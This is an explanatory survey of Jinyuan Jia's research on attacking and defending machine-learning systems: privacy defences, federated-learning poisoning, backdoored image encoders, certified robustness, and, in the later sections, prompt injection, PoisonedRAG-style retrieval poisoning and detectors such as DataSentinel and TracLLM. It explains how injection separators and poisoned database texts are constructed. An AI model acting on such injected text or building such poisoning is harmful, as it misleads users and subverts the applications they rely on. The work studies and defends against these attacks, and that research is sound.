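# Jinyuan Jia's research on poisoning and prompt-injection attacks against language-model systems

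## Attacks, privacy defences and robustness proofs before language models, 2018 to 2022

Jinyuan Jia is a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University who works on the security of machine learning. He studies how someone who controls part of a system's data can change what the system does, and how to stop them. According to Penn State's directory, he earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2016, a master's at Iowa State University in 2019 and a doctorate at Duke University in 2022. Neil Zhenqiang Gong supervised the doctorate and co-wrote most of the early work below. Jia then held a postdoctoral post with Bo Li at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He writes on his homepage that he now focuses on finding security and safety problems in systems built on language models, and on making those systems more trustworthy.

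A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is software that gives an LLM an instruction and some data, such as a web page, an email or a document. If the application can also act through tools, for example by sending messages, it is an agent. Prompt injection means placing text in the data so that the LLM performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the LLM answers from relevant texts that the application fetches from a database, so anyone who can write to the database can try to influence its answers. Two common measures in this field are the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result, and utility, which is how well the system still does the user's task.

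Before turning to LLMs in 2023, Jia worked mostly on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can slightly change an input to a classifier in use so that it gets a different label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or updates from which the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture.

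### Adversarial noise as a privacy defence

Jia's early work at Duke used adversarial examples, usually considered a threat, as a privacy defence. If an attacker uses a classifier to pry into someone's data, the defender can try to fool that classifier.

Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, applied this to attribute inference, where an attacker predicts something private about a user from something public. In their test, the attacker predicted a user's city from their ratings of apps on Google Play, after learning the link from people who disclose both. Across 25 cities, a neural network predicted the correct city for 39% of the test users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city.

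AttriGuard works in two phases. For each of the 25 cities, it first searches for the smallest change to a user's ratings that makes a classifier output that city. The defender can't see the attacker's classifier, so it trains its own and relies on transfer, meaning that noise that fools one classifier tends to fool another that has learned the same relationship. In the second phase, the software picks a city at random and applies the matching change. It sets the probability of each city as close as possible to a target distribution (for instance, the share of known users in each city) while keeping the expected number of changed ratings within a limit. Changes that alter many ratings are therefore chosen less often. The defender never needs the user's real city, so a break-in at the defender would not expose it.

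With at most four changed ratings per user on average, the accuracy of several attacks fell by 75%, leaving the neural network about as accurate as guessing the most common city. Attacks that first tried to remove the noise from the ratings also lost accuracy, but more slowly. The defence requires each user to publish a few ratings they never gave.

(An unrelated defence has the same name. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, protect LLM agents from prompt injection by re-running each proposed tool call with the outside data stripped of its commanding force, and blocking calls that do not survive. He and Zhu are at Zhejiang University, and Jia is not an author.)

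The second privacy defence is against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on patients of a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to give higher confidence scores on records they were trained on. Many classifiers return a vector of confidence scores, one per class, and the attacker trains a second classifier to use those scores to tell members from non-members.

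*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the score vector before the user sees it. It first looks for noise that makes the defender's own membership classifier no better than chance, then adds that noise with a probability that keeps the expected distortion under a budget. The search accepts only noise that keeps the same class highest-scoring, so the predicted label never changes. Jia and his co-authors required this because even a 1% loss of label accuracy may be intolerable in finance or healthcare. MemGuard also gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so an attacker can't recover the true scores by asking repeatedly.

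On a dataset of location check-ins, the best attack distinguished members from non-members with 81.1% accuracy without MemGuard. When MemGuard could change the scores by about 0.8 in total (the maximum is 2), the accuracy of every attack tested fell to 50%, the same as random guessing.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues got around MemGuard by using only the predicted label, which the defence leaves unchanged. They measured how much noise they had to add to a record before its label changed, on the theory that training records lie further from the boundary between classes. On the same location data, MemGuard cut the accuracy of their confidence-based attack from 92.6% to 50.0%, while the label-only attack stayed at 89.2% with or without it.

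There were signs of the problem in MemGuard's own results. Its location classifier was right on 100% of its training records and about 60% of others. An attacker who calls every misclassified record a non-member and every other record a member would be right about 70% of the time, and MemGuard's changes to the scores can't affect that. Jia and his co-authors had tested two attacks adapted to their defence, but both still relied on the scores.

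The 89.2% result took 10,000 queries per record, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks struggle to identify many members when false alarms must be rare. Still, MemGuard does not stop a determined attacker. Of the remedies Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, only training with differential privacy (which limits how much any one record can influence the model) and very strong regularization consistently reduced the leak. Both lowered accuracy considerably unless the model started from features learned on other data.

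### Steering a shared model

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Each round, a server sends out the current model, the devices (clients) train it on their own data and send their versions back, and the server combines them. If the server just averages them, a single malicious client can in principle change the result arbitrarily. Researchers had therefore proposed "Byzantine-robust" rules to tolerate clients that fail or send false updates. Krum picks the submitted model closest to its neighbours. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, while a third rule takes the median of each parameter.

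Fang, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2019) attacked all three rules in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, the attacker estimates which way the shared model would move without interference, then has the compromised clients submit models that pull it the opposite way as far as the rule allows. Against Krum, the compromised clients submit nearly identical models, so that each has the close neighbours Krum selects for. One round does limited damage, but the deviations accumulate over many rounds.

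The attacker compromised 20 of 100 clients and could see only those 20. The error rate of a neural network on handwritten digits rose from 0.11 to 0.75 under Krum, from 0.06 to 0.28 under the median and from 0.06 to 0.14 under trimmed mean. On pictures of clothing, Krum's error reached 0.90, which is no better than chance for ten classes. A simpler attack, flipping the labels on the compromised clients' data, did not change Krum's error. These results are consistent with the theorems behind the rules, which bound the error only up to an unstated constant that can be large enough in practice to ruin the model.

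How much this matters depends on how many clients an attacker can control. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks start to do noticeable damage once the attacker controls more than 10% to 15% of clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that no attacker controls that many in a real deployment. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so reaching the 25% assumed in the strongest published attacks would mean controlling 250 million phones. With 1% of clients compromised, existing robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most of the settings tested, and capping the size of each client's update protected about as well as the more sophisticated rules.

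The objection is a good one for keyboards, but the same paper also reports that under plain averaging, which real applications used at the time, compromising just 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on one handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%. So some defence is needed, even if only a simple one. Fang and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not have to break into phones if fake clients can register, in which case the share of clients the attacker controls depends on how hard it is to sign up. Their attack has become a standard test. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) include it among the 15 attacks in their benchmark of 17 defences.

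### One backdoor, many classifiers

Most organisations build an image model by downloading an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a feature vector), and training a small classifier on top. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) studied what happens when an attacker supplies the encoder but does not tamper with the classifier or its training data.

The attack retrains a clean encoder with two aims. For effectiveness, any picture with the trigger should get nearly the same feature vector as a reference picture of the attacker's chosen class, such as a photo of a truck, and the reference picture should keep its original features. For utility, pictures without the trigger should also keep their original features, so that nobody notices the attack. The training minimises a weighted sum of the losses for these aims. When Jia and colleagues removed the utility term,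 accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9% because the classifier built on the encoder no longer recognised the truck.

They then tried two publicly released encoders, one from Google, trained on ImageNet, and the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The attack success rate was between 98.9% and 100% on all three downstream tasks, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped by less than two percentage points. A single modified encoder could also attack three tasks at once. The attack depends on the victim's classifier labelling the reference picture correctly. One truck photo gave a success rate of 99.7% and another 0.2%, but using several photos together solved this problem.

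Existing detectors performed poorly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished classifier, flagged none of the three classifiers it examined. MNTD, which trains a model to recognise backdoored models, did no better than random guessing on the classifiers. Getting the encoder from a trusted source does prevent the attack, because the attack requires a victim who uses an untrusted one.

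*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) offers a better defence for people who have little choice of encoder. It checks each incoming picture instead of the model. It slides a patch of random pixels across the picture and measures, at each position, how similar the encoder's features are to those of the untouched picture. Covering a small area of a clean picture changes the features little, but if the picture contains a trigger, the similarity drops sharply when the patch hides part of it, so the scores fall into two clusters. When a statistical test finds two clusters, TrojanDec takes the version with the lowest similarity, where the patch most likely covers the trigger, and uses an image-generating model to fill in the patched area.

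Against BadEncoder in its default setting, this cut the ASR from 100% to 1.4% with almost no loss of accuracy, and on an attacked CLIP encoder it missed at most 1.2% of the triggered images. It needs no clean data and only query access to the encoder, but it makes many queries, one for each position of the patch. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch, and Liu and colleagues leave other kinds to future work.

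DECREE, a detector that scans the encoder itself, catches BadEncoder in two widely used encoders, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes a newer backdoor that it misses in both. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) returns to checking pictures one at a time, again without auxiliary data.

### Proofs and what they cover

MemGuard stopped every attack its authors tried, but an attack they had not anticipated defeated it. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle of new defences and new attacks with a proof that a prediction can't change while the attacker stays within a stated limit. The natural measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably stays correct within that limit.

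Much of Jia's work here builds on randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier. To label a picture, make many copies, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classify them all and return the most common label. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label under this noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Then the winner stays the same for every change to the picture whose length (the square root of the summed squared changes) is less than

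R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the picture a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, whatever the classifier does inside. The formula gives the distance at which the worst possible classifier would let the runner-up draw level.

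If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Jia, Cao and colleagues extended the proof to the top k labels in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Many services return several candidate labels, so what matters is whether the right one is among them. To remove it from the first k, an attacker has to raise k other labels above it, and the weaker ones start with much lower probabilities. If σ is again 0.5 and the right label has probability 0.5, the strongest rival 0.4 and the next 0.05, the right label is guaranteed to stay first only for changes of length up to 0.06. It is guaranteed to stay in the first two for changes up to 0.41, because the rival at 0.05 would also have to overtake it. On ImageNet, with changes of length up to 0.5, Jia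 and his co-authors certified 62.8% of test images for the top five labels, compared with the 49% that Cohen and his co-authors had certified for the top one.

The same voting idea also defends against poisoned training data. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Jia, Cao and Gong analysed bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on small random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. If 100 of 60,000 training examples are poisoned and each sample holds 30, about 95% of the samples contain no poison. The attacker controls at most the other 5% of the votes, so a label that leads by more than about ten percentage points still wins. On handwritten digits, they reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% when an attacker could arbitrarily change, delete or insert 100 training examples.

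FCert (2024) extends this to classifiers that learn from only a handful of labelled examples on top of a large pretrained model. Its first author is Yanting Wang, a doctoral student of Jia's. For each class, FCert measures the distance from the new input to each labelled example, discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. With five examples per class and two distances discarded at each end, an attacker who controls two of the examples can't move the remaining distance outside the range of distances to the clean examples. This is the trimmed mean, which Fang and colleagues had manipulated in federated learning, but FCert also computes the worst case for each input and certifies the label only if that worst case leaves it unchanged. MMCert (2024), also led by Wang, certifies models that combine several kinds of input, such as a colour image and a depth image, by voting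 over random parts of each.

These proofs are sound, but they cover only small changes. Spread over all the values in a standard 224 by 224 colour image, a change of length 0.64 is less than half of one brightness step out of 255 per value, far smaller than the white square BadEncoder uses. Other proofs are made for patches, and Jia and colleagues tested one of them, PatchGuard, against BadEncoder. It reduced the ASR to between 46% and 60%, but the certified accuracy was zero on all three tasks. Smoothing also estimates its probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and each prediction requires thousands of runs of the classifier.

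The two certified methods also lowered accuracy when nobody attacked the system. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with 1,000 clients learning to classify small photographs, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while the certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1%.

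## Defining prompt injection and poisoning retrieval databases, 2023 to 2024

An attack on an LLM may need neither computed noise nor tampered training data. The LLM reads its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, so a plain sentence in the data may be enough to redirect it. By 2023 bloggers and researchers had shown this on individual products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat, but they had no common definition of the attack and no way to compare one defence with another. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, supplied both. They first posted the paper in October 2023 and revised it in November 2025. (The second author is Yuqi Jia of Duke. Jinyuan Jia is the fourth.)

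### A definition of prompt injection

Their running example is an application that screens job applicants. The hiring manager's instruction is to say whether the applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming tool, and the data is the applicant's résumé. An applicant without that experience can add a line telling the LLM to answer yes, and write it in white on a white background so that no human reader notices.

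The hiring manager's question is the target task, and what the applicant wants done is the injected task. Each has an instruction and some data. Call these s and x for the target task, and s′ and x′ for the injected task. Normally the LLM receives s ⊕ x, where ⊕ joins two texts. A prompt injection attack is a function A that produces contaminated data,

x̃ = A(x, s′, x′),

so that the LLM receives s ⊕ x̃ and performs the injected task. The attacker controls only the data, and need not know the instruction or which LLM the application uses.

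The attacks known at the time all have the form x̃ = x ⊕ z ⊕ s′ ⊕ x′ and differ only in the separator z. In the naive attack, z is empty. The escape-characters attack uses a character such as a line break to suggest that a new section has begun. Context ignoring uses a sentence telling the LLM to disregard the preceding text, and fake completion uses a made-up answer to the target task so that the task looks finished. Liu and colleagues added a fifth, the Combined Attack, which joins the three non-empty separators.

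Their main measure is the attack success value (ASV), or how well the LLM does the injected task while under attack. For tasks with a single right answer it works like the ASR, and for summarisation and grammar correction it is an average quality score. A low ASV may only mean the LLM is bad at the injected task, so they also report two more numbers. Performance under no attacks (PNA) is the LLM's score when asked directly to do a task. The matching rate (MR) compares the LLM's answers under attack with the answers it gives when asked directly.

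Suppose the injected task is to label 100 messages as spam or not. Asked directly, the LLM labels 90 correctly, so the PNA is 0.90. Under attack it labels 72 correctly, so the ASV is 0.72. It gives 80 messages the same label both times, so the MR is 0.80. When the injected task was summarisation, GPT-4's ASV was only about 0.4, but its PNA was 0.41, so it did the task almost as well under attack as when asked directly.

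The benchmark covers five attacks, ten defences, ten LLMs and seven tasks. Each task served as both target and injected task, making 49 pairings. The Combined Attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average MR of 0.78 across all pairings and LLMs. On GPT-4 its ASV was about 0.75, compared with 0.70 for fake completion and 0.62 for the naive attack. The separators helped, but appending an instruction without them worked much of the time, even though GPT-4 received the target task's instruction and the data in separate messages with different roles.

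Larger models tended to be more vulnerable (the correlation between size and ASV was 0.63), and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better. The correlation is weak evidence, since it rests on ten models and OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4.

Of the ten defences, five try to prevent the attack. The most effective was to have the LLM paraphrase the data first, which cut GPT-4's average ASV to about 0.21. But this also rewrites clean data, and the score for grammar correction fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphrase removes the mistakes the user wanted corrected. Breaking words into smaller pieces, putting the data in quotation marks, repeating the user's instruction after the data, and warning the LLM about malicious users each left the average ASV between 0.38 and 0.48.

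The other five defences try to detect contaminated data. Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. The basic version missed at least 77% of Combined Attacks, because injected instructions are usually fluent. Asking GPT-4 whether the data was safe caught every attack but also flagged between 15% and 93% of clean data, depending on the task. Known-answer detection did best, though it missed 86% of fake-completion attacks on one task. It later became the basis of a detector called DataSentinel.

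Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the ten defences was sufficient. They also pointed out that detection alone leaves the user without an answer, because it doesn't recover the clean data. They released the benchmark as Open-Prompt-Injection and described its attacks as the minimum that a new defence should be tested against. This description is fair, because all five attacks are handwritten and none adapts to the defence.

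### False facts instead of instructions

Every attack in that benchmark puts an instruction in the data, which a detector can look for. An attacker who can write to a RAG database may not need an instruction, because a false statement in the database can lead the LLM to give the wrong answer even when it does exactly what the user asked. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge corruption. Jia is the senior author, and the group first posted the paper in February 2024.

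The retriever in a RAG system turns the question and every text in the database into vectors, then passes the LLM the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses some target questions and a false target answer for each, and can add N texts per question to the database. They can't read the database or query the LLM. In the black-box setting they also know nothing about the retriever, while in the white-box setting they have its parameters, as anyone would if the system used a public retriever.

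An attacker can often add texts to the database easily. Its contents may come from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, or from web pages, which anyone can publish. If a company's database is private, the attacker could be an employee.

Formally, let Q₁ to Q_M be the target questions, R₁ to R_M the target answers, D the clean database and Γ the set of false texts. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise

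(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ],

where E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts retrieved for question Qᵢ from the corrupted database, and 1[·] is 1 if the LLM gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is just the ASR. Maximising it directly would be expensive and would need access to the LLM's parameters, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each false text. The retriever must pick the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the LLM must give the target answer when it has only that text to go on (the generation condition).

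The two requirements can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. A persuasive false statement may be worded so differently from the question that the retriever does not return it. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts. The attacker has an LLM write the first part, which makes the false claim, and checks that it produces the target answer. The second part helps the text get retrieved. In the black-box setting it is the question, which matches well under any reasonable retriever and does not contradict the claim. In the white-box setting the attacker adjusts it to raise the similarity further.

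In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the attacker wants the answer to be Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. The false texts therefore describe him leaving Apple to run OpenAI. The database still contains texts naming Sam Altman, but the retriever ranks the false ones higher.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, whose databases held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They attacked ten questions at a time and added five false texts for each, so only 50 of the millions of texts in a database were false. The retriever returned five texts per question. Against PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the black-box attack had an attack success rate of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the same system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

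The table compares this with simpler attacks. The figure in brackets is the share of the retrieved texts that came from the attacker.

| Attack on PaLM 2 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| An injected instruction | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| The false claim alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
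| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

On HotpotQA, the false claims worked well on their own because the retriever returned them anyway. The part of each false text aimed at the retriever matters only when the retriever would otherwise miss that text, as it often did on the other two datasets.

Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker (success rates were 97%, 94% and 90%), so keeping the retriever secret would not protect a system. The black-box attack success rate stayed between 88% and 99% across eight LLMs, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. It was lower against a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching and can search several times before answering, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. The attack had little effect on other questions. Of 1,000 tested, 0.3% retrieved a false text and none got a different answer.

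The eight LLMs behind these figures all date from 2023, and researchers retested knowledge corruption in 2026. The ASR counts any reply that contains the target answer as a success. When Zou and colleagues read the replies to the Natural Questions attacks themselves, the rate they found was up to eight percentage points lower for some models, but one point higher for PaLM 2 in the black-box test.

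The bigger issue is that the attacker supplied five texts and the retriever returned five. In most cases the LLM therefore received only false texts that agreed with each other, so it is not surprising that its answers matched them.

One defence is to retrieve more texts than the attacker is likely to have added. If only five false texts target a question and the retriever returns 50, at least 45 are clean and some probably contain the right answer. This lowers the attack success rate, but on HotpotQA it was still 41% with 50 texts. An attacker can also add more false texts, and the longer context requires more computation for every answer.

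Other defences did worse. Paraphrasing the user's question, so that it no longer matched the wording the attacker expected, cut the ASR on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. The drop was small because the retriever compares meanings, which paraphrasing preserves. Perplexity filters could not catch the false texts without also flagging many clean ones, because an LLM had written the false claims in fluent English. Filtering out duplicates changed nothing, since the filter removed only exact copies and the attacker's LLM had worded each claim differently.

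### Outvoting the false texts

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), working outside Jia's group, proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. This defence does not need to recognise false texts. If the LLM reads all the retrieved passages together, one false passage can sway the whole answer. RobustRAG has the LLM answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one false passage can corrupt only one of those answers. It follows the same logic as the certified bagging defence that Jia, Cao and Gong analysed in 2021.

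Combining the answers is harder than counting votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. It then asks the LLM to answer the question again using only the remaining keywords, without the passages. In the default setting for short answers, if ten passages each yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers, so a name that comes from only one false passage is discarded.

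The attacker still has some influence, because a word that appears in one clean answer is kept if just one more answer contains it. The software therefore lists every set of keywords that the attacker could cause it to keep, has the LLM answer from each set, and certifies the question only if all of those answers are right. A second version, better suited to long answers, adds up the probabilities that the LLM gives to each possible next word across the passages, so a single passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

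Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one false passage among ten. Against systems with no defence, a single false passage from the PoisonedRAG attack gave an ASR of 76% to 80% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and 37% to 38% on Natural Questions. The attack can therefore work without filling the whole context, although filling it makes the attack much stronger.

On RealtimeQA with the model Mistral-7B, the keyword version of RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, slightly above the undefended system's 69%. Certified accuracy against one injected passage was 38%. Accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack was much higher, at 72%, because the certified figure covers the worst possible passage and the actual attack did not use one. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary RAG.

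The guarantee requires that useful clean passages outnumber false ones. It falls to zero when five of the ten passages are false, and in PoisonedRAG's standard test nearly all of the passages are false. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a web search. This argument seems right for popular questions but is less convincing for obscure ones, which have few clean pages, or for a company database that an insider can write to. Xiang and colleagues accept that stronger attackers require a separate defence at the retrieval stage.

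RobustRAG also has trouble with questions that require combining facts from several passages, because the LLM processes passages together only if they are in the same group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from a single passage, and suggest splitting multi-passage questions into simpler sub-questions.

### One text for many questions

PoisonedRAG also takes a lot of work. The attacker has to predict each question and write five texts for it, so 2,000 questions would take 10,000 texts. In the black-box version, all five texts contain the question word for word. A filter could look for that repetition, but the duplicate filter that Zou and colleagues tried compares only whole texts. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on which Jia is again the senior author, reports that attacks designed for single questions either need too many texts or lose much of their effect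 when the attacker targets a large and varied set of questions.

UniC-RAG sorts the target questions into groups with similar meanings and writes one text per group. As in PoisonedRAG, each text has a part for the retriever and a part for the LLM. The attacker optimises the retriever part to maximise its average similarity to the group's questions. K-means, the usual grouping method, produced some groups with more than 20 questions and others with only one, and matching a large group with a single text was difficult. Geng and colleagues therefore designed a method that keeps the groups about the same size. They also start the search for each new text from the previous one, which already works for other questions.

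UniC-RAG added 100 malicious texts to a database of millions and had an attack success rate of over 90% on sets of 500 to 2,000 questions. With 2,000 questions, each text covers 20 on average. Paraphrasing, retrieving more texts and several RAG systems designed to be robust were not enough to stop the attack.

The wider reach limits what the attacker can do, because one text can't supply a different false answer to each of 20 questions. The attacker has to want the same result from all of them. Geng and colleagues tried making the LLM show a malicious link, output a harmful command or refuse to answer. UniC-RAG also requires the retriever's parameters, while PoisonedRAG does not. By default, the part of UniC-RAG's text meant for the LLM is a prompt injection, so it contains instructions that a detector can look for. PoisonedRAG's texts don't contain such instructions, which is one of its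 main advantages.

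## Detecting injected instructions and tracing answers to their sources, 2025 to 2026

A defence against malicious text in an LLM's context can prevent the attack, detect it or trace it afterwards. Prevention aims to keep the LLM on the user's task even when the context contains an injection. The user still gets an answer, but nobody gets a warning if prevention fails. Detection examines the context and raises an alarm, which can stop the attack but leaves the user without an answer. A detector that checks for instructions will also miss false facts like those in PoisonedRAG. Tracing begins after the LLM has produced an output that someone knows is wrong, and searches for the passages that caused it. It works for false facts as well as instructions.

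### A detector that is easy to distract

Known-answer detection, the best detector in the 2023 benchmark, relies on an LLM's tendency to follow injected instructions. Before the application processes data, a separate detector LLM receives it with an instruction to repeat a secret key (a random string of letters) and ignore the text that follows. The detector LLM should repeat the key if the data is clean, but it may follow an injected instruction instead, so a missing key indicates an attack.

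An LLM that is good at ignoring injections is therefore a bad detector. Liu, Jia and colleagues showed this in *DataSentinel* (2025) with two LLMs that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Used as known-answer detectors, these LLMs missed 99% and 95% of the attacks designed to get past them. The same LLMs also ran the application, where about one in twenty of the missed attacks still worked. An LLM can ignore an injected instruction as a detector but follow it in the application because its response depends partly on the instruction that comes before the injected one, which differs between the two uses.

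DataSentinel instead trains the detector LLM to be unusually susceptible to injected instructions. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step simulates an attacker by searching for contaminated data that makes the detector LLM repeat the key while the application's LLM still performs the injected task. The outer step retrains the detector LLM not to repeat the key on that data but still to repeat it on clean data.

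Let g be the detector LLM, d its instruction, k the key, f the application's LLM and y′ the output the attacker wants. As before, s is the user's instruction, x the clean data and x̃ the contaminated data. The loss ℓ is small when an LLM's output is close to the wanted text. Training solves

min over g of { avg max over x̃ of [ −ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ x̃)) − α · ℓ(y′, f(s ⊕ x̃)) ] + β · avg ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ x)) },

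where the first average is over pairs of target and injected tasks, the second is over clean data, and α and β are weights. The maximisation finds data for which both losses in the square brackets are small, so the key comes back and the attack works. The minimisation then changes g to make the first of those losses large again. The last term limits false alarms by penalising g when it fails to repeat the key on clean data.

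The problem can't be solved exactly, so the inner step optimises only the separator between the clean data and the injected task, and uses the same separator for every pair. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost 90 cents, according to Liu and colleagues.

In tests against nine existing attacks on the seven tasks from the 2023 benchmark, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean data and missed at most 7% of contaminated data. Ordinary known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean data and missed up to 21% of the injections from one computer-optimised attack.

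In a harder test, the attacker knew everything except the key and could rewrite all of the data. The injected task was always to judge whether a text was positive or negative. For six of the seven target tasks, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks, while ordinary known-answer detection missed between 18% and 53%. A version of DataSentinel trained without the inner step missed between 16% and 43%, so most of the benefit came from training against a simulated attacker.

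On the seventh target task, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. Here the user, like the attacker, wanted a text classified as positive or negative, so the attacker needed only wording that produced the wrong label, not an injected instruction. This makes the attack an ordinary adversarial example.

Other researchers later found a structural weakness in known-answer detection. The detector LLM processes the key and the attacker's text together, so an attacker can write text that makes the detector return the key during the check and still takes effect in the application.

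DataSentinel can also raise a false alarm when the data contains a harmless instruction, such as a user's own request in a chat. *PIShield* (2025), another detector from Jia's group, is trained on labelled examples to recognise injections from an LLM's internal features. It can raise the same false alarm because it searches the data for any text that resembles an instruction.

### Tracing an answer through a long context

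In 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, advice that came from a Reddit joke the search had retrieved. The developers needed to know which text was responsible, even though there was no attacker or injected instruction. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases, which finds the K passages in a context that contributed most to a given output.

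A simple way to score a passage is to give it to the LLM on its own and measure how likely the LLM is to produce the same answer. This takes a few seconds for a whole document, but it fails when the answer depends on two passages together. Another way is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This fails when several passages would each be enough to produce the answer, because removing one changes little.

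Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle both cases. The software puts the passages in a random order, adds them to the context one by one, and records how much each addition raises the probability of the answer. A passage's score is its average increase over many orders. With 200 passages, each order takes 200 queries to the LLM, many of them with most of the document in the context. On stories averaging 18,000 words, 20 orders took more than 70 minutes per answer.

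TracLLM reduces this cost by scoring groups of passages and discarding the groups that contribute little. Suppose there are eight passages and the LLM has answered that Alice is taller than Charlie. Passage 3 says that Alice is taller than Bob, passage 6 says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the others are irrelevant. We want the two passages that contributed most to the answer, so K is 2.

TracLLM first makes four groups: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. For simplicity, this example assumes the probability of the answer is 1 if the context contains both passages 3 and 6, and 0 otherwise. In every order, the later of groups 3–4 and 5–6 then scores 1, and the other three groups score 0. Over many orders, 3–4 and 5–6 each average 0.5. TracLLM discards the other groups and splits these two into single passages. In the second round, passages 3 and 6 average 0.5 while 4 and 5 get 0, so the search returns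 3 and 6.

This saves very little with eight passages, but with 200 passages and K set to 5, the search takes six rounds of at most ten groups each, so one order needs at most 58 queries instead of 200. The contexts also get shorter each round.

Two further steps make the scores more accurate. In the example, passage 3 scores 0 in half the orders only because passage 6 comes after it. TracLLM therefore averages only the highest 20% of each group's scores, which here would raise both passages from 0.5 to 1. It also runs the search with all three scoring methods and gives each passage its highest score from any of them.

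Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, with a malicious instruction inserted five times. TracLLM returned five passages per answer, and 94% to 98% of those were malicious. It found 77% to 84% of the malicious passages. It often could not return them all, because an instruction that crossed a passage boundary made two passages malicious, bringing the total to more than five. Tracing each answer took six to eleven minutes. When the context was 50 retrieved texts, including five false ones from PoisonedRAG, TracLLM found 79% to 89% of the false texts in under two and a half minutes.

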